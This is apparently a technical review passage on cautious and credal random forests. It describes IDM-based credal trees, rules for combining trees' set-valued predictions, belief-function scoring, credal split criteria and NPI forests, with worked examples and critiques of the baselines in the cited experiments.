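*Credal discrete classifier* (Chen, Gilet and colleagues, 2025) makes the estimated probabilities imprecise with belief functions, which can assign weight to a group of outcomes without dividing it among them. Each possible prediction then has an interval of expected losses instead of a single value, and the classifier can return several classes when the intervals do not identify a single best one. The method is meant to withstand imperfect data and changes in distribution. The paper reports that, on several benchmark datasets, the classifier struck a balance between accuracy and determinacy and often matched or outperformed precise classifiers.

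## Forests that return several classes when the trees lack data

Each leaf of a decision tree already holds the class counts that the IDM needs, so making one tree cautious is easy. Making a forest cautious is harder because its trees can return different sets of classes for the same object, and the forest has to combine them into one answer. Most work on cautious forests concerns this step.

### A single credal tree

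Abellán and Masegosa introduced the imprecise credal decision tree in 2012, and Moral-García and colleagues build their forest from these trees. The split rule measures entropy on the IDM's credal set instead of on the raw class proportions. A node becomes a leaf when no remaining feature reduces that entropy. To classify an object, the algorithm applies the IDM and interval dominance to the class counts in the leaf the object reaches.

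At s = 1, a leaf returns several classes when they tie, and in an empty leaf all classes tie. A leaf can be empty because the tree makes a branch for each possible value of a feature, including values that no training example at that node has. On the 34 datasets that Moral-García and colleagues used, the single tree returned one class for 94.8% of test cases and an average of 5.2 classes for the rest. Many of these large sets probably came from empty leaves, because five classes rarely tie otherwise.

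### Uniting, intersecting and averaging the intervals

Suppose a forest has three trees, the classes are A, B and C, and an object reaches leaves with class counts (3, 1, 0), (1, 3, 0) and (5, 0, 0). The table gives the IDM intervals for s = 1 and then three simple ways of combining them.

| Source | A | B | C | Returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf (3, 1, 0) | 0.60 to 0.80 | 0.20 to 0.40 | 0 to 0.20 | A |
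| Leaf (1, 3, 0) | 0.20 to 0.40 | 0.60 to 0.80 | 0 to 0.20 | B |
| Leaf (5, 0, 0) | 0.83 to 1 | 0 to 0.17 | 0 to 0.17 | A |
| Union | 0.20 to 1 | 0 to 0.80 | 0 to 0.20 | A and B |
| Intersection | empty | empty | 0 to 0.17 | nothing |
| Average | 0.54 to 0.73 | 0.27 to 0.46 | 0 to 0.19 | A |

The union runs from the lowest lower bound to the highest upper bound, so a single unusual tree can widen it. Here it only just excludes C, and under Troffaes's strict version of dominance it would keep all three classes. Fink (2012), in *Ensemble methods for classification trees under imprecise probabilities*, tested the union on 5,000 artificial two-class problems, training 50 trees on 50 examples each time. On 311 of them, the forest returned both classes for all 1,000 test cases. Of the rules Fink compared, the union was the most accurate when it gave a single label, but it did so for few cases.

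The intersection keeps only the distributions that every tree allows. The first two leaves share no value for the probability of A, so the intersection is empty. Such conflicts are very common with a hundred trees.

Averaging the trees' lower bounds and upper bounds always gives a valid set of intervals, but it hides disagreement between trees. In an example from Fink, one tree's interval for the probability of a class is 0.1 to 0.2 and another's is 0.6 to 0.7. The averaged interval, 0.35 to 0.45, is as narrow as either of these and overlaps neither. It also leads to a single label, although the two trees predict different classes.

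With many classes, averaging the trees' probability intervals can fail in the opposite direction, by returning too many classes. The averaged intervals all have the same width, and the upper bound for a class with no examples in any of the leaves equals that width. If the leading class's average lower bound is less than this upper bound, the forest also returns every class that has no examples. On a dataset of 26 letters, interval averaging returned 12.2 letters on average when it returned more than one.

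### Minimum-vote-against

In the method of Moral-García and colleagues, each tree produces its own set of classes before the forest combines the results. Each tree votes against every class it has eliminated, and the forest returns the class or classes with the fewest votes against them. In the example, A has one vote against it, B has two and C has three, so the forest returns A.

Moral-García and colleagues chose the minimum-vote-against rule to make the forest as informative as possible, accepting a higher risk of error. The forest returns several classes only when they tie for the fewest votes against, which seldom happens with a hundred trees. If 99 trees retain both A and B and one tree eliminates B, the forest returns only A. Fink had described this problem for majority voting in which each tree votes for every class it retains. That rule is equivalent to minimum-vote-against, since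 the class with the most votes for it has the fewest against it. Fink's thesis had tested this equivalent method several years before Moral-García and colleagues presented theirs as the first ensemble method for imprecise classification.

The parameter s, which is supposed to control caution, has little effect on how often such a forest abstains. Fink varied s from 0.5 to 5 on heart-scan data from 267 patients. Depending on s, a single tree returned just one class in about 88% to 100% of cases, while a forest of 50 trees always did so in more than 99.5%. Raising s made the forest's labels less accurate. With a larger s, more trees return several classes, and the few that still eliminate a class determine the forest's result.

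Moral-García and colleagues compare a forest of 100 trees with a single imprecise tree on 34 datasets, which have 76 to 20,000 examples and 3 to 48 classes. The table gives averages over the datasets, from ten repetitions of ten-fold cross-validation.

| Measure | Single imprecise tree | Forest with minimum-vote-against |
|---|---|---|
| Determinacy | 0.948 | 0.997 |
| Single-label accuracy | 0.802 | 0.804 |
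| Set accuracy | 0.888 | 0.779 |
| Average size of multi-class predictions | 5.23 | 2.70 |
| Discounted accuracy | 0.776 | 0.802 |
| MIC | 1.365 | 1.425 |

The forest had significantly higher discounted accuracy on 16 datasets and significantly higher MIC on 14, and it was not significantly worse on any. The largest gain in discounted accuracy, from 0.770 to 0.884, was on a dataset of handwritten digits.

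Bagging nearly eliminated abstention, with the forest returning several classes for only 0.35% of cases. That is less than one case in a dataset the size of iris, so the forest's lower set accuracy is based on very few predictions. Because it almost always returns one class, its discounted accuracy of 0.802 is nearly the same as ordinary accuracy. A precise forest would therefore have been the natural comparison, but Moral-García and colleagues did not include one. The experiment shows that a hundred credal trees are better than one, but not whether they are better than a hundred ordinary trees or whether the few remaining abstentions are useful.

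### Weighing the size of a set against the support for it

In *Cautious Decision-Making for Tree Ensembles* (2023), Zhang, Quost and Masson make the trade-off between risk and information explicit by choosing the set of classes with the best guaranteed score, using the same discounts for set size as u65 and u80. Their method uses belief functions, which Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s. A belief function starts from masses that add up to 1, each assigned to a class or a group of classes. Mass on the group {A, B} supports "A or B" without favouring either. The belief in a set S is the total mass on the classes in S and on groups made up only of those classes.

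Suppose the forest returns a set S of k classes, and let d(k) be the discount for a set of that size. Consider some mass on a group G. If G lies inside S, the prediction is correct whichever member of G is the true class, and it earns d(k). If G contains a class outside S, that class could be the true one, so the guaranteed score is 0. Adding these worst cases over all the mass gives

guaranteed score of S = d(k) × Bel(S).

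Enlarging S raises the belief but lowers the discount. Zhang and colleagues apply this formula in two ways.

The averaging rule works with the trees' lower probabilities:

1. For each tree, assign each class a mass equal to its lower probability. Assign the remaining s/(N+s) to the group of all classes.
2. Average these masses over the trees.
3. Sort the classes by mass, and calculate the guaranteed score of the top class, the top two, the top three and so on.
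4. Return the set with the highest score.

With K classes, only K sets need checking, because the best set of a given size always consists of the classes with the largest masses.

The voting rule starts from the set of classes that interval dominance leaves in each tree. Each of the T trees puts a mass of 1/T on its set, and the forest again returns the set with the highest guaranteed score. Because the masses can now lie on any group of classes, the best pair may not contain the best single class, and an exhaustive search would have to check almost 2^K sets for K classes, or about 67 million for 26 letters.

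Zhang and colleagues reduce the search with three shortcuts. They consider only sets of up to five classes, which leaves 83,681 of the 67 million. They stop as soon as no larger set can score higher. Under u65, for example, no pair can score higher than a single class whose score is above 0.65, because belief cannot exceed 1. Finally, when checking sets of a given size, they ignore classes that appear only in trees' votes for larger sets. In their timing tests, this last step made little difference to the total time below about 15 classes but helped considerably with many more.

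For the three leaves in the example, averaging gives A a mass of 0.544, B 0.267, and the group of all classes 0.189. Under the voting rule, A gets two thirds of the mass and B gets one third.

| Set | Averaging: belief | u65 | u80 | Voting: belief | u65 | u80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.544 | **0.544** | 0.544 | 0.667 | **0.667** | 0.667 |
| A and B | 0.811 | 0.527 | **0.649** | 1 | 0.650 | **0.800** |
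| A, B and C | 1 | 0.467 | 0.600 | 1 | 0.467 | 0.600 |

Both rules return A under the u65 discount and the pair of A and B under u80. The more generous discount makes the forest more cautious, even with the same trees and data.

Setting s to 0 makes every interval a single number, and the averaging rule becomes an ordinary forest that maximises expected u65 or u80. It gives A a probability of 0.667 and B 0.333, and returns the same sets as before. So in this example the abstention comes from the discount and the disagreement between the trees, not from the width of the intervals.

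The width does matter at s = 2. The masses of A and B fall to 0.460 and 0.222, and returning all three classes has the highest guaranteed score, 0.467 under u65 and 0.600 under u80. The averaging rule therefore includes C, although none of the 13 training examples in the three leaves belongs to C. The printed pseudocode instead returns A under u65 and both A and B under u80, because it leaves out the mass on the group of all classes even when it evaluates that group. This omission is unlikely to affect problems with dozens of classes, where returning all of them is heavily discounted, but it can change the result when there are two or three.

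### Tests on vowels, letters and spectra

Zhang and colleagues compared their rules with minimum-vote-against and interval averaging on three datasets: vowel (990 examples, 11 classes), letter (2,000 examples, 26 classes) and spectrometer (531 examples, 48 classes). Each forest had 100 trees. In each of ten folds, they chose the value of s that gave each rule its best u65 score on separate validation data. Their own rules also used the u65 discount to make decisions. The table gives means and standard deviations over the folds.

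| Dataset and rule | Determinacy | Single-label accuracy | Set accuracy | Set size | u65 | u80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vowel, minimum-vote-against | 0.995 ± 0.007 | 0.952 ± 0.024 | 0.944 ± 0.168 | 2.0 ± 0.0 | 0.950 ± 0.025 | 0.950 ± 0.024 |
| Vowel, interval averaging | 0.918 ± 0.032 | 0.982 ± 0.015 | 0.974 ± 0.063 | 2.4 ± 0.3 | 0.948 ± 0.019 | 0.960 ± 0.017 |
| Vowel, voting rule | 0.874 ± 0.036 | 0.991 ± 0.013 | 0.967 ± 0.056 | 2.1 ± 0.1 | 0.944 ± 0.016 | 0.963 ± 0.013 |
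| Vowel, averaging rule | 0.867 ± 0.038 | 0.994 ± 0.011 | 0.962 ± 0.053 | 2.1 ± 0.1 | 0.941 ± 0.017 | 0.960 ± 0.013 |
| Letter, minimum-vote-against | 0.988 ± 0.008 | 0.861 ± 0.026 | 0.717 ± 0.259 | 2.1 ± 0.2 | 0.855 ± 0.026 | 0.856 ± 0.026 |
| Letter, interval averaging | 0.772 ± 0.026 | 0.964 ± 0.016 | 0.949 ± 0.030 | 12.2 ± 1.4 | 0.809 ± 0.023 | 0.826 ± 0.022 |
| Letter, voting rule | 0.816 ± 0.026 | 0.943 ± 0.018 | 0.710 ± 0.078 | 2.1 ± 0.1 | 0.852 ± 0.021 | 0.871 ± 0.020 |
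| Letter, averaging rule | 0.811 ± 0.026 | 0.949 ± 0.016 | 0.728 ± 0.071 | 2.2 ± 0.1 | 0.856 ± 0.020 | 0.876 ± 0.019 |
| Spectrometer, minimum-vote-against | 0.978 ± 0.023 | 0.550 ± 0.068 | 0.741 ± 0.280 | 2.1 ± 0.2 | 0.545 ± 0.066 | 0.546 ± 0.066 |
| Spectrometer, interval averaging | 0.544 ± 0.071 | 0.694 ± 0.074 | 0.817 ± 0.080 | 9.6 ± 3.2 | 0.538 ± 0.050 | 0.580 ± 0.052 |
| Spectrometer, voting rule | 0.480 ± 0.063 | 0.700 ± 0.076 | 0.722 ± 0.097 | 2.1 ± 0.1 | 0.571 ± 0.051 | 0.626 ± 0.055 |
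| Spectrometer, averaging rule | 0.499 ± 0.064 | 0.690 ± 0.077 | 0.712 ± 0.099 | 2.1 ± 0.1 | 0.568 ± 0.052 | 0.621 ± 0.055 |

The new rules return several classes far more often than minimum-vote-against, but nearly always only two, so on the letter and spectrometer datasets their answers contain far fewer classes than those of interval averaging. There is no clear difference between the averaging and voting rules, but the averaging rule takes much less computation.

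The new rules' advantage over minimum-vote-against depends on the score. Under u65, the differences are smaller than one standard deviation on every dataset, and minimum-vote-against is slightly ahead on vowel. Under u80, the new rules lead on all three datasets, but only the gap of about 0.08 on spectrometer clearly exceeds one standard deviation.

A rough calculation helps explain this pattern. If minimum-vote-against and the voting rule agree wherever the voting rule returns one class, then minimum-vote-against was right on about 64% of the remaining cases on vowel, 44% on letter and 39% on spectrometer. Its overall accuracies were much higher, at 95%, 86% and 55%, so the cases where the voting rule returned several classes were indeed hard. On letter, however, those sets contained the true class only 71% of the time. Two-class sets with that success rate average 0.46 under u65, hardly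 more than the 0.44 from a single guess, but 0.57 under u80.

Zhang and colleagues compared four ways of combining imprecise trees, but did not compare them with a precise forest that maximises the same discounted score. That comparison matters because, as the worked example shows, the precise forest can abstain on the same objects.

*Cautious classifier ensembles for set-valued decision-making* (Zhang, Quost and Masson, 2025) gives the current version of the method. It presents the two rules as a general way to combine probability intervals from classifiers, with forests as the main application, and extends the experiments from three datasets to 15. The aim is still to balance accuracy and determinacy by maximising the guaranteed discounted score.

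### Weighted trees and two-class problems

The multi-class rules grew out of a method for two classes. *Counterfactual Explanations for Cautious Random Forests* (Zhang, Quost and Masson, 2026) describes the latest form of that method. A tree supports A if A's lower probability is at least 0.5, which happens when A's count exceeds B's by at least s. It supports B if B's count exceeds A's by at least s, and is otherwise undecided. With equal weights, the forest returns a single class only if more than half of all the trees support it. Undecided trees count toward the total, so if 48 trees support A, 30 support B and 22 are undecided, the forest returns both classes.

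This rule is less cautious about disagreement than the multi-class voting rule. If 51 trees support A and 49 support B, it returns A, whereas the voting rule returns both classes. To return a single label, the voting rule needs at least 65% of the trees under u65 and 80% under u80. The 2026 paper attributes abstention to scarce data in the leaves and to conflict between trees near a class boundary. Under the two-class rule, conflict leads to abstention only if some trees are undecided or the vote is tied.

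The trees need not have equal weights. In *Cautious Random Forests*, Zhang, Quost and Masson (2021) weighted each tree by its uncertainty about the object being classified. A possible drawback is that the forest becomes less cautious about objects for which many trees have little data, if uncertain trees receive less weight and the weights still add up to 1.

*Cautious weighted random forests* (2023), by the same three researchers, instead learns the weights by minimising a loss function that combines determinacy and accuracy. The user can adjust this function to make the forest more or less cautious. The function is convex, so any local minimum is also a global minimum. In tests on 25 UCI datasets, the paper reports a better compromise between informative and cautious predictions, and better adaptation to noise in the training data.

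When a cautious forest returns a pair of classes, someone still has to choose between them. The 2026 paper offers a method to help with this choice. For each class, it searches for the smallest change to an object's features that would make the forest return only that class. The search requires the altered object to resemble the training data and can hold features such as age fixed. For a patient with an undecided diagnosis, the result might show that slightly higher blood pressure would settle the prediction. That could help a doctor choose which measurement to repeat, but it does not show which diagnosis is correct.

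### Whether leaf size measures lack of data

Because the width of an IDM interval is s/(N+s), all these methods treat a small leaf as scarce evidence. But leaf size depends strongly on the rule for when to stop splitting. At s = 1, intervals can be as wide as 0.5 if a leaf may contain a single example, but no wider than about 0.09 if every leaf must contain at least ten, however unusual the object is.

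Zhang and colleagues used the second setting in their 2023 experiments, with trees that normally keep splitting until each leaf contains only one class. For a leaf with n examples of a single class, the averaging rule gives that class a mass of n/(n+s). At s = 1 this is 0.5 for one example, 0.83 for five and 0.99 for a hundred, so the rule amounts to a vote in which larger leaves count for more. Under the voting rule, the same leaf supports only its own class if n is greater than s, and every class otherwise. A forest with many one-example leaves can therefore behave very differently at s = 0.99 and s = 1.

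Leaf size in such trees also depends on how mixed the classes are. Suppose two equally common classes are completely mixed along one feature. A fully grown tree makes a leaf for each run of neighbouring examples with the same label. The average run has two examples, and the average interval for a new object is about 0.31 wide at s = 1, whatever the size of the dataset. With 100,000 training examples, the interval is still that wide even though the uncertainty is almost entirely aleatoric.

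Now suppose that 100 examples of class A lie between −1 and 0 and 100 of class B lie between 0 and 1. One split separates the classes into two leaves of 100 examples each. An object at 1,000 falls into the leaf for B and gets an interval 0.01 wide, even though no training example is near it. The trees in a forest would all agree on B, so combining them would not help. Basing the interval on leaf size here gives wide intervals where data are plentiful and a narrow one where there are none, which is the opposite of what the credal interpretation requires.

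Leaf size still has some use despite this objection. A class with only three training examples cannot produce a large pure leaf anywhere, so small leaves do reflect scarcity in a small dataset. Disagreement between trees can also reveal a lack of data. When there is a wide gap between two classes, trees grown on different bootstrap samples may put the boundary in different places and so give different predictions for objects in the gap. Neither leaf size nor disagreement helps with objects beyond the outermost training examples.

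Bagging also distorts the counts. In a large bootstrap sample, about 42% of the distinct examples appear more than once. If the IDM uses counts from that sample, as in the forest of Moral-García and colleagues, it treats these copies as independent evidence. A leaf that contains one patient drawn three times gets an interval of width 0.25 instead of 0.5.

Credal trees are less affected by the problem of fully grown trees because their split rule often stops growth earlier. A larger s widens the interval for a leaf of a given size, but it also discourages splitting, which makes the leaves larger and the intervals narrower. Fink varied s and the minimum leaf size together on the heart-scan data and found that a minimum of one example gave the best accuracy for both single trees and forests. This result supports leaving the trees unrestricted when accuracy is the goal, but the experiment did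 not test whether wide intervals occur where training examples are sparse.

*Combining Decision Tree Predictions under Consideration of Uncertainty*, a bachelor's thesis, examined whether accounting for leaf size improves predictions. Ordinary leaf probabilities worked badly for single trees, but in random forests no alternative was significantly better. Averaging over many trees seems to reduce the harm from small leaves. In *Combining Predictions under Uncertainty*, Busch, Kulessa and colleagues (2022) point out that averaging probabilities, unlike voting, already takes some uncertainty into account.

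A credal set can also be built from the differences between the trees' predictions instead of from their leaf counts. Nguyen, Zhang and Destercke (2025) do this in *Credal Ensembling in Multi-Class Classification*, using distances between the distributions that an ensemble's members predict. They test the method on set-valued prediction, rejecting uncertain cases, and choosing which new examples to label. Such a set does not depend directly on the stopping rule, but it would still be narrow for the object at 1,000, because every tree predicts B there.

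## Credal sets used in training to get a better single-label forest

Cautious forests use credal sets when they classify an object. Another group of methods uses them only during training, to decide how to split trees or weight them. The finished forest returns one class for every object, so its accuracy can be compared directly with an ordinary random forest's. On benchmark data without added label errors, the best forest with a credal split rule gains about one percentage point. Much of that gain may come from ordinary smoothing rather than from imprecise probability. Forests with credal tree weights gain between two and three points when trained on only 10 to 40 examples, but in those tests the researchers tuned only the weighted forest.

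### Splitting on the highest entropy in the credal set

Joaquín Abellán and Serafín Moral published the split rule for credal decision trees in 2003. An ordinary tree chooses the test with the largest information gain, which is the reduction in the average entropy of the observed class proportions. Abellán and Moral replace the observed proportions in each node with the IDM's credal set, and use the highest entropy of any distribution in that set. In *Increasing diversity in Random Forest learning algorithm via imprecise probabilities* (2018), Abellán, Mantas and colleagues find this distribution by assigning the s unseen observations to the rarest classes, which makes the counts as even as possible. With class counts of 1, 2 and 4 and s = 1, the unseen observation goes to the first class, and the distribution is (2/8, 2/8, 4/8). If classes tie for the smallest count, they share the unseen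 observation.

Suppose a node holds three examples of class A and one of class B, and a test sends two of the As down one branch and the remaining A and B down the other.

| Node | Observed counts (A:B) | Entropy in bits | Counts with the unseen observation | Highest entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the split | 3:1 | 0.811 | 3:2 | 0.971 |
| First branch | 2:0 | 0 | 2:1 | 0.918 |
| Second branch | 1:1 | 1 | 1.5:1.5 | 1 |
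| Gain from splitting | | 0.311 | | 0.012 |

With ten times as many examples in the same proportions, the ordinary gain is still 0.311, but the imprecise gain rises to 0.20. Most of the change comes from the pure branch, because one unseen observation of class B raises the entropy to 0.92 bits in a 2:0 branch but only to 0.28 bits in a 20:0 branch.

Each branch gets its own unseen observation, so the rule penalises tests that spread the examples over many small branches. For example, a patient number takes a different value for each of the four examples. Splitting on it gives an ordinary gain of 0.811, the largest possible at this node, although a patient number is useless for classifying new patients. The imprecise gain is −0.029, because every single-example branch has a highest entropy of 1 bit.

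Ordinary information gain is never negative. The imprecise gain is negative when the extra uncertainty of the smaller branches outweighs the information in the test. This happens when a feature unrelated to the class splits a 30:10 node into two branches of 15:5, for a gain of −0.024. It can also happen with a feature that appears informative. In an example from Abellán and colleagues, a 9:4 node can be split into 5:3 and 4:1 by one feature, or into 2:2, 5:2 and 2:0 by another. The ordinary gains are 0.025 and 0.118, but both imprecise gains are about −0.023. (The printed value for the first feature is closer to zero because of an arithmetic slip, but it is also negative.)

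A credal tree stops growing at a node when no available feature has a positive gain. The leaf then returns its most frequent class or, if there is a tie, the most frequent class in the parent node. The imprecise trees in cautious forests grow the same way and differ only at the leaf.

### Credal-C4.5

*Credal decision trees in noisy domains* (Mantas and Abellán, 2014) added the rule to C4.5, Ross Quinlan's widely used tree algorithm. C4.5 divides each feature's information gain by the feature's entropy, which reduces the advantage of features with many values. It also prunes the finished tree, removing branches unlikely to help with new cases. Credal-C4.5 keeps both steps but uses the imprecise gain. It also treats the share of examples in each branch as imprecise, and gives the unseen observation to the branch with the highest entropy. In the four-example node, the weights of the pure and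 mixed branches change from 1/2 each to 2/5 and 3/5, which reduces the gain from 0.012 to 0.004.

Mantas and Abellán compared C4.5 and Credal-C4.5 on 50 UCI datasets, with ten repetitions of ten-fold cross-validation. On the original data, C4.5 had an average accuracy of 82.62%, while Credal-C4.5's ranged from 82.54% at s = 0.25 to 82.35% at s = 1. They found no significant difference with a Friedman test, which compares the methods' average ranks across datasets. Credal-C4.5 was significantly better only when they had changed at least 10% of the training labels.

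### Credal random forests

In 2017, Abellán, Mantas and Castellano applied the split rule to random forests. Their Credal Random Forest uses s = 1 and otherwise follows the usual procedure. A node stops splitting if none of the randomly selected features has a positive imprecise gain. A tree can therefore stop early because the random selection contained no useful feature, whereas an ordinary unpruned tree would continue.

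The Random Credal Random Forest (2018) also draws a value of s for each tree from 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5, 3 and 3.5. Combining trees works best when each is accurate but they make different mistakes, and changing s can change which feature a tree selects. Abellán and colleagues illustrate this with a node containing 5 examples of one class and 10 of the other, which three features split as follows.

| Feature | Branches | Gain, s = 0 | Gain, s = 1 | Gain, s = 2 |
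|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4:10 and 1:0 | **0.113** | 0.031 | 0.020 |
| Second | 4:4 and 1:6 | 0.109 | **0.043** | 0.016 |
| Third | 3:9 and 2:1 | 0.086 | 0.042 | **0.025** |

With s = 0, the ordinary rule, the tree splits on a feature that separates one example from the other 14. Each of the other two values of s leads to a different feature. Varying s can therefore make trees differ, but the paper does not measure how much they differ in real forests.

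Abellán and colleagues tested both forests on 100 UCI datasets, again with ten repetitions of ten-fold cross-validation. Every method used 100 unpruned trees. The table shows the results on the original data. Lower ranks are better.

| Method | Average accuracy | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| Bagged credal trees | 82.34% | 3.94 |
| Bagged C4.5 trees | 82.84% | 3.66 |
| Random forest | 84.01% | 2.89 |
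| Credal Random Forest | 84.89% | 2.36 |
| Random Credal Random Forest | 84.98% | 2.16 |

In the Nemenyi test, which compares the methods in pairs, a difference in average rank is significant if it is at least 0.61. The Random Credal Random Forest was significantly better than the ordinary forest, but the Credal Random Forest was not. The two credal forests did not differ significantly. The small difference between them may come from a higher average s rather than greater variety among the trees. The random values of s average 2.25, compared with a fixed value of 1 in the Credal Random Forest. Testing a forest with s fixed at 2.25 would have distinguished these explanations. Abellán and colleagues chose the range of s after trying single trees on the same 100 datasets, which may slightly favour their method.

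Five datasets supply more than half of the Credal Random Forest's average gain over the ordinary forest. It gained between 7 and 14 points on each of them. One has only ten examples, and two are versions of the same data on 107 bridges, in which some features have up to 54 values. Bagged C4.5 trees, which were also unpruned, beat the ordinary forest on all five.

On the other two of the five datasets, the credal forests were about as accurate as a rule that always returns the most common class. In the Haberman data on breast cancer surgery, 225 of 306 patients survived for at least five years, so always predicting survival is 73.5% accurate. The ordinary forest scored 65.4%, the Credal Random Forest 72.6%, and the random version 73.0%. On the post-operative patient data, the three forests scored 61.0%, 70.6% and 70.8%, compared with 71.1% for always returning the most common class. The credal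 forests seem to gain here by avoiding splits that fit chance patterns.

Stopping early can also reduce accuracy when the data are plentiful and follow complicated rules. On the nursery dataset, which has 12,960 examples, the ordinary forest was 99.2% accurate, while the two credal forests were 96.9% and 96.0% accurate.

### Weighting trees by their lower probabilities

An ordinary forest that averages the probabilities of T trees gives each tree a weight of 1/T. In *Imprecise Weighted Extensions of Random Forests for Classification and Regression*, Utkin, Kovalev and Coolen leave the trees unchanged but choose weights that give the true classes of the training examples a high average probability, even if each leaf has the least favourable distribution in its IDM credal set. In *Imprecise Extensions of Random Forests and Random Survival Forests*, Utkin, Kovalev and colleagues (2019) also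 apply the idea to forests that predict the time until an event.

The least favourable distribution gives the example's true class its lower probability. If the example lands in a leaf of n examples, of which m belong to its class, that probability is m/(n + s). Adding these values over all the training examples gives a score A_t for tree t. The method then chooses weights w_t that minimise

λ Σ w_t² − Σ A_t w_t,

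where the weights must add up to 1 and stay within set limits. A larger λ keeps them closer to equal. If none of the limits is reached, the solution is

w_t = 1/T + (A_t − Ā)/(2λ),

where Ā is the average score. A tree therefore receives more weight if it places many training examples in large leaves dominated by their own class. At s = 1, an example in a pure leaf of one adds 0.5 to the score, and an example in a pure leaf of nine adds 0.9. At s = 0, both add 1, so trees with only pure leaves would all score the same on the examples used to grow them.

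Utkin and colleagues tested the method on 16 UCI datasets, training on only 10 to 40 examples and averaging over 100 random splits into training and test data. With 10 examples, average accuracy rose from 72.96% for the ordinary forest to 75.72% for the weighted forest at s = 1. With 40 examples, it rose from 75.61% to 78.20%. The weighted forest did better on every dataset at every training size, and t-tests across the datasets gave p-values below 0.0001.

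These tests overstate the evidence because the researchers tuned only the weighted forest. For each s, they tried 315 combinations of the limits on the weights, the number of groups into which they pooled the trees, and λ, then reported the best results. The paper doesn't mention using separate data to choose the best combination. Some combinations keep the weights nearly equal, so the best one was unlikely to do worse than the ordinary forest.

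The experiment also does not isolate the effect of imprecision, because Utkin and colleagues did not test s = 0, which would give a precise weighted forest. Average accuracy fell slightly as s rose from 1 to 3 and then 5. They write that the weights are meant to make the forest's decisions robust to imprecise leaf estimates, not to improve performance, although their experiments measure accuracy.

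The same approach extends to the deep forest of Zhou and Feng, which arranges forests in layers and passes the class probabilities from one layer to the next as extra features, so an unreliable leaf estimate can also affect later layers. *A deep forest classifier with weights of class probability distribution subsets* (Utkin, Kovalev and Meldo, 2019) uses another of Walley's imprecise models to define sets of leaf distributions and assigns weights to these sets. *An imprecise deep forest for classification* (Utkin, 2020) builds the IDM into the deep forest and compares the result with the original on real data.

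### Forests based on nonparametric predictive inference

Nonparametric predictive inference (NPI) provides lower and upper probabilities without a parameter like s. It starts from Hill's assumption that, if n observations are arranged in order, the next one is equally likely to fall into any of the n + 1 intervals between and beyond them. For an outcome that occurred k times in n yes-or-no trials, the probability that it occurs next lies between k/(n+1) and (k+1)/(n+1), the same interval the IDM gives at s = 1. With three or more classes, the interval for a class with count k runs from (k−1)/n to (k+1)/n, cut off at 0 and 1. *Direct Nonparametric Predictive Inference Classification Trees* (2021) notes that the maximum-entropy split rule can use this model instead of the IDM.

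*Contributions to Nonparametric Predictive Inference* (Ghonem, 2025) builds forests with a different split rule, which Alharbi developed for single trees. The rule links each value of a feature to a class, usually the one that occurs most often with it, and calculates the lower and upper probabilities that this link will be correct for the next object. A node splits only if both are higher than the corresponding probabilities for simply predicting the most common class.

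In the 3:1 node, predicting class A is correct with probability between 0.60 and 0.80. With the test that produces branches of 2:0 and 1:1, the bounds are 0.47 and 0.87. The node does not split because 0.47 is below 0.60. With ten times the data, the bounds are 0.73 to 0.76 without the test and 0.71 to 0.77 with it, so the node still does not split. More data in these proportions would never change this, because three quarters of the examples are classified correctly with or without the test. The test scores well under the maximum-entropy rule because it produces a pure branch and leaves a smaller mixed branch for later tests to separate.

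Ghonem compared forests of 100 trees on 20 UCI datasets, using ten-fold cross-validation. The averages below come from the individual results.

| Method | Average accuracy over 20 datasets |
|---|---|
| Single NPI tree | 81.7% |
| Bagged NPI trees | 82.4% |
| Bagged trees with the maximum-entropy rule and NPI intervals | 82.6% |
| NPI forest with early stopping | 83.1% |
| NPI forest with fully grown trees | 83.9% |
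| Ordinary random forest | 84.1% |

The NPI forest with early stopping was less accurate than the ordinary forest on ten datasets and more accurate on six. On the hypothyroid data, where about 92.3% of cases belong to one class, it scored 92.5%, compared with 99.6% for the ordinary forest. Ghonem attributes this to shallow trees, which result from combining a stopping rule with a random selection of features. Letting the trees grow fully raised the score to 98.7%. Early stopping helped on the small post-operative dataset, where the NPI forest scored 71.1% with it and 65.6% without it, the same as the ordinary forest.

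With fully grown trees, the NPI forest did better than the ordinary forest on seven datasets and worse on eight. Ghonem reports no significance tests for these comparisons. Besides their use of imprecise probability, the two forests also differ in how they split, since the ordinary forest makes only two-way splits and the NPI forest makes a branch for each value of a feature.

### Imprecision or regularisation

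Regularisation keeps a model simpler, or its estimates more moderate, so that it does not fit accidental patterns in the training data. The maximum-entropy rule has this effect but does not need a credal set to achieve it, because the highest-entropy distribution is a single distribution, found by adding s observations to the rarest classes. One could therefore describe the rule as ordinary information gain calculated from smoothed counts.

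The more familiar Bayes-Laplace rule, which produces a single precise distribution, gives similar results. The table applies it to the earlier examples.

| Split | Ordinary gain | Imprecise gain, s = 1 | Gain with Bayes-Laplace smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3:1 into 2:0 and 1:1 | 0.311 | 0.012 | 0.013 |
| 30:10 into 20:0 and 10:10 | 0.311 | 0.201 | 0.196 |
| 3:1 into four single examples | 0.811 | −0.029 | 0.000 |
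| 9:4 into 5:3 and 4:1 | 0.025 | −0.023 | −0.011 |
| 9:4 into 2:2, 5:2 and 2:0 | 0.118 | −0.023 | −0.009 |

With Bayes-Laplace smoothing, a tree that stops when no gain is positive would make the same decision in all five cases. The two rules will not always give the same result, especially with many classes, because Bayes-Laplace smoothing adds one observation per class while the IDM adds s in total.

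The experiments also suggest that regularisation explains much of the gain. In preliminary tests by Abellán and colleagues, single unpruned trees with random feature selection improved from 76.75% at s = 0 to 78.10% at s = 1. Credal-C4.5 showed no such gain over C4.5 when both pruned their trees, although that comparison used fewer datasets and a different type of tree. *AdaptativeCC4.5* (2018), by Abellán, Mantas and Castellano, links s to overfitting and describes changing s as a way to reduce the model's variance. Pruning may not replace the credal rule when many labels are wrong. *A New Robust Classifier on Noise Domains* (2017), by Abellán, Castellano and Mantas, reports that bagged, pruned credal trees outperformed bagged C4.5 and random forests at medium to high levels of label noise.

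A fair test would compare the Credal Random Forest with an ordinary forest that uses Bayes-Laplace smoothing in its splits and the same stopping rule. Another useful baseline would be an ordinary forest with a tuned minimum leaf size or minimum gain. For the Random Credal Random Forest, the baseline could draw a different minimum leaf size for each tree, which would also vary the trees without a credal set. Using C4.5's gain ratio in the ordinary forest would show how much of the improvement on data like the bridges comes from penalising features with many values. For Utkin's weighted forest, the missing baseline is s = 0 with the same 315 combinations. In each comparison, the researchers would need to choose both methods' settings using only the training data.

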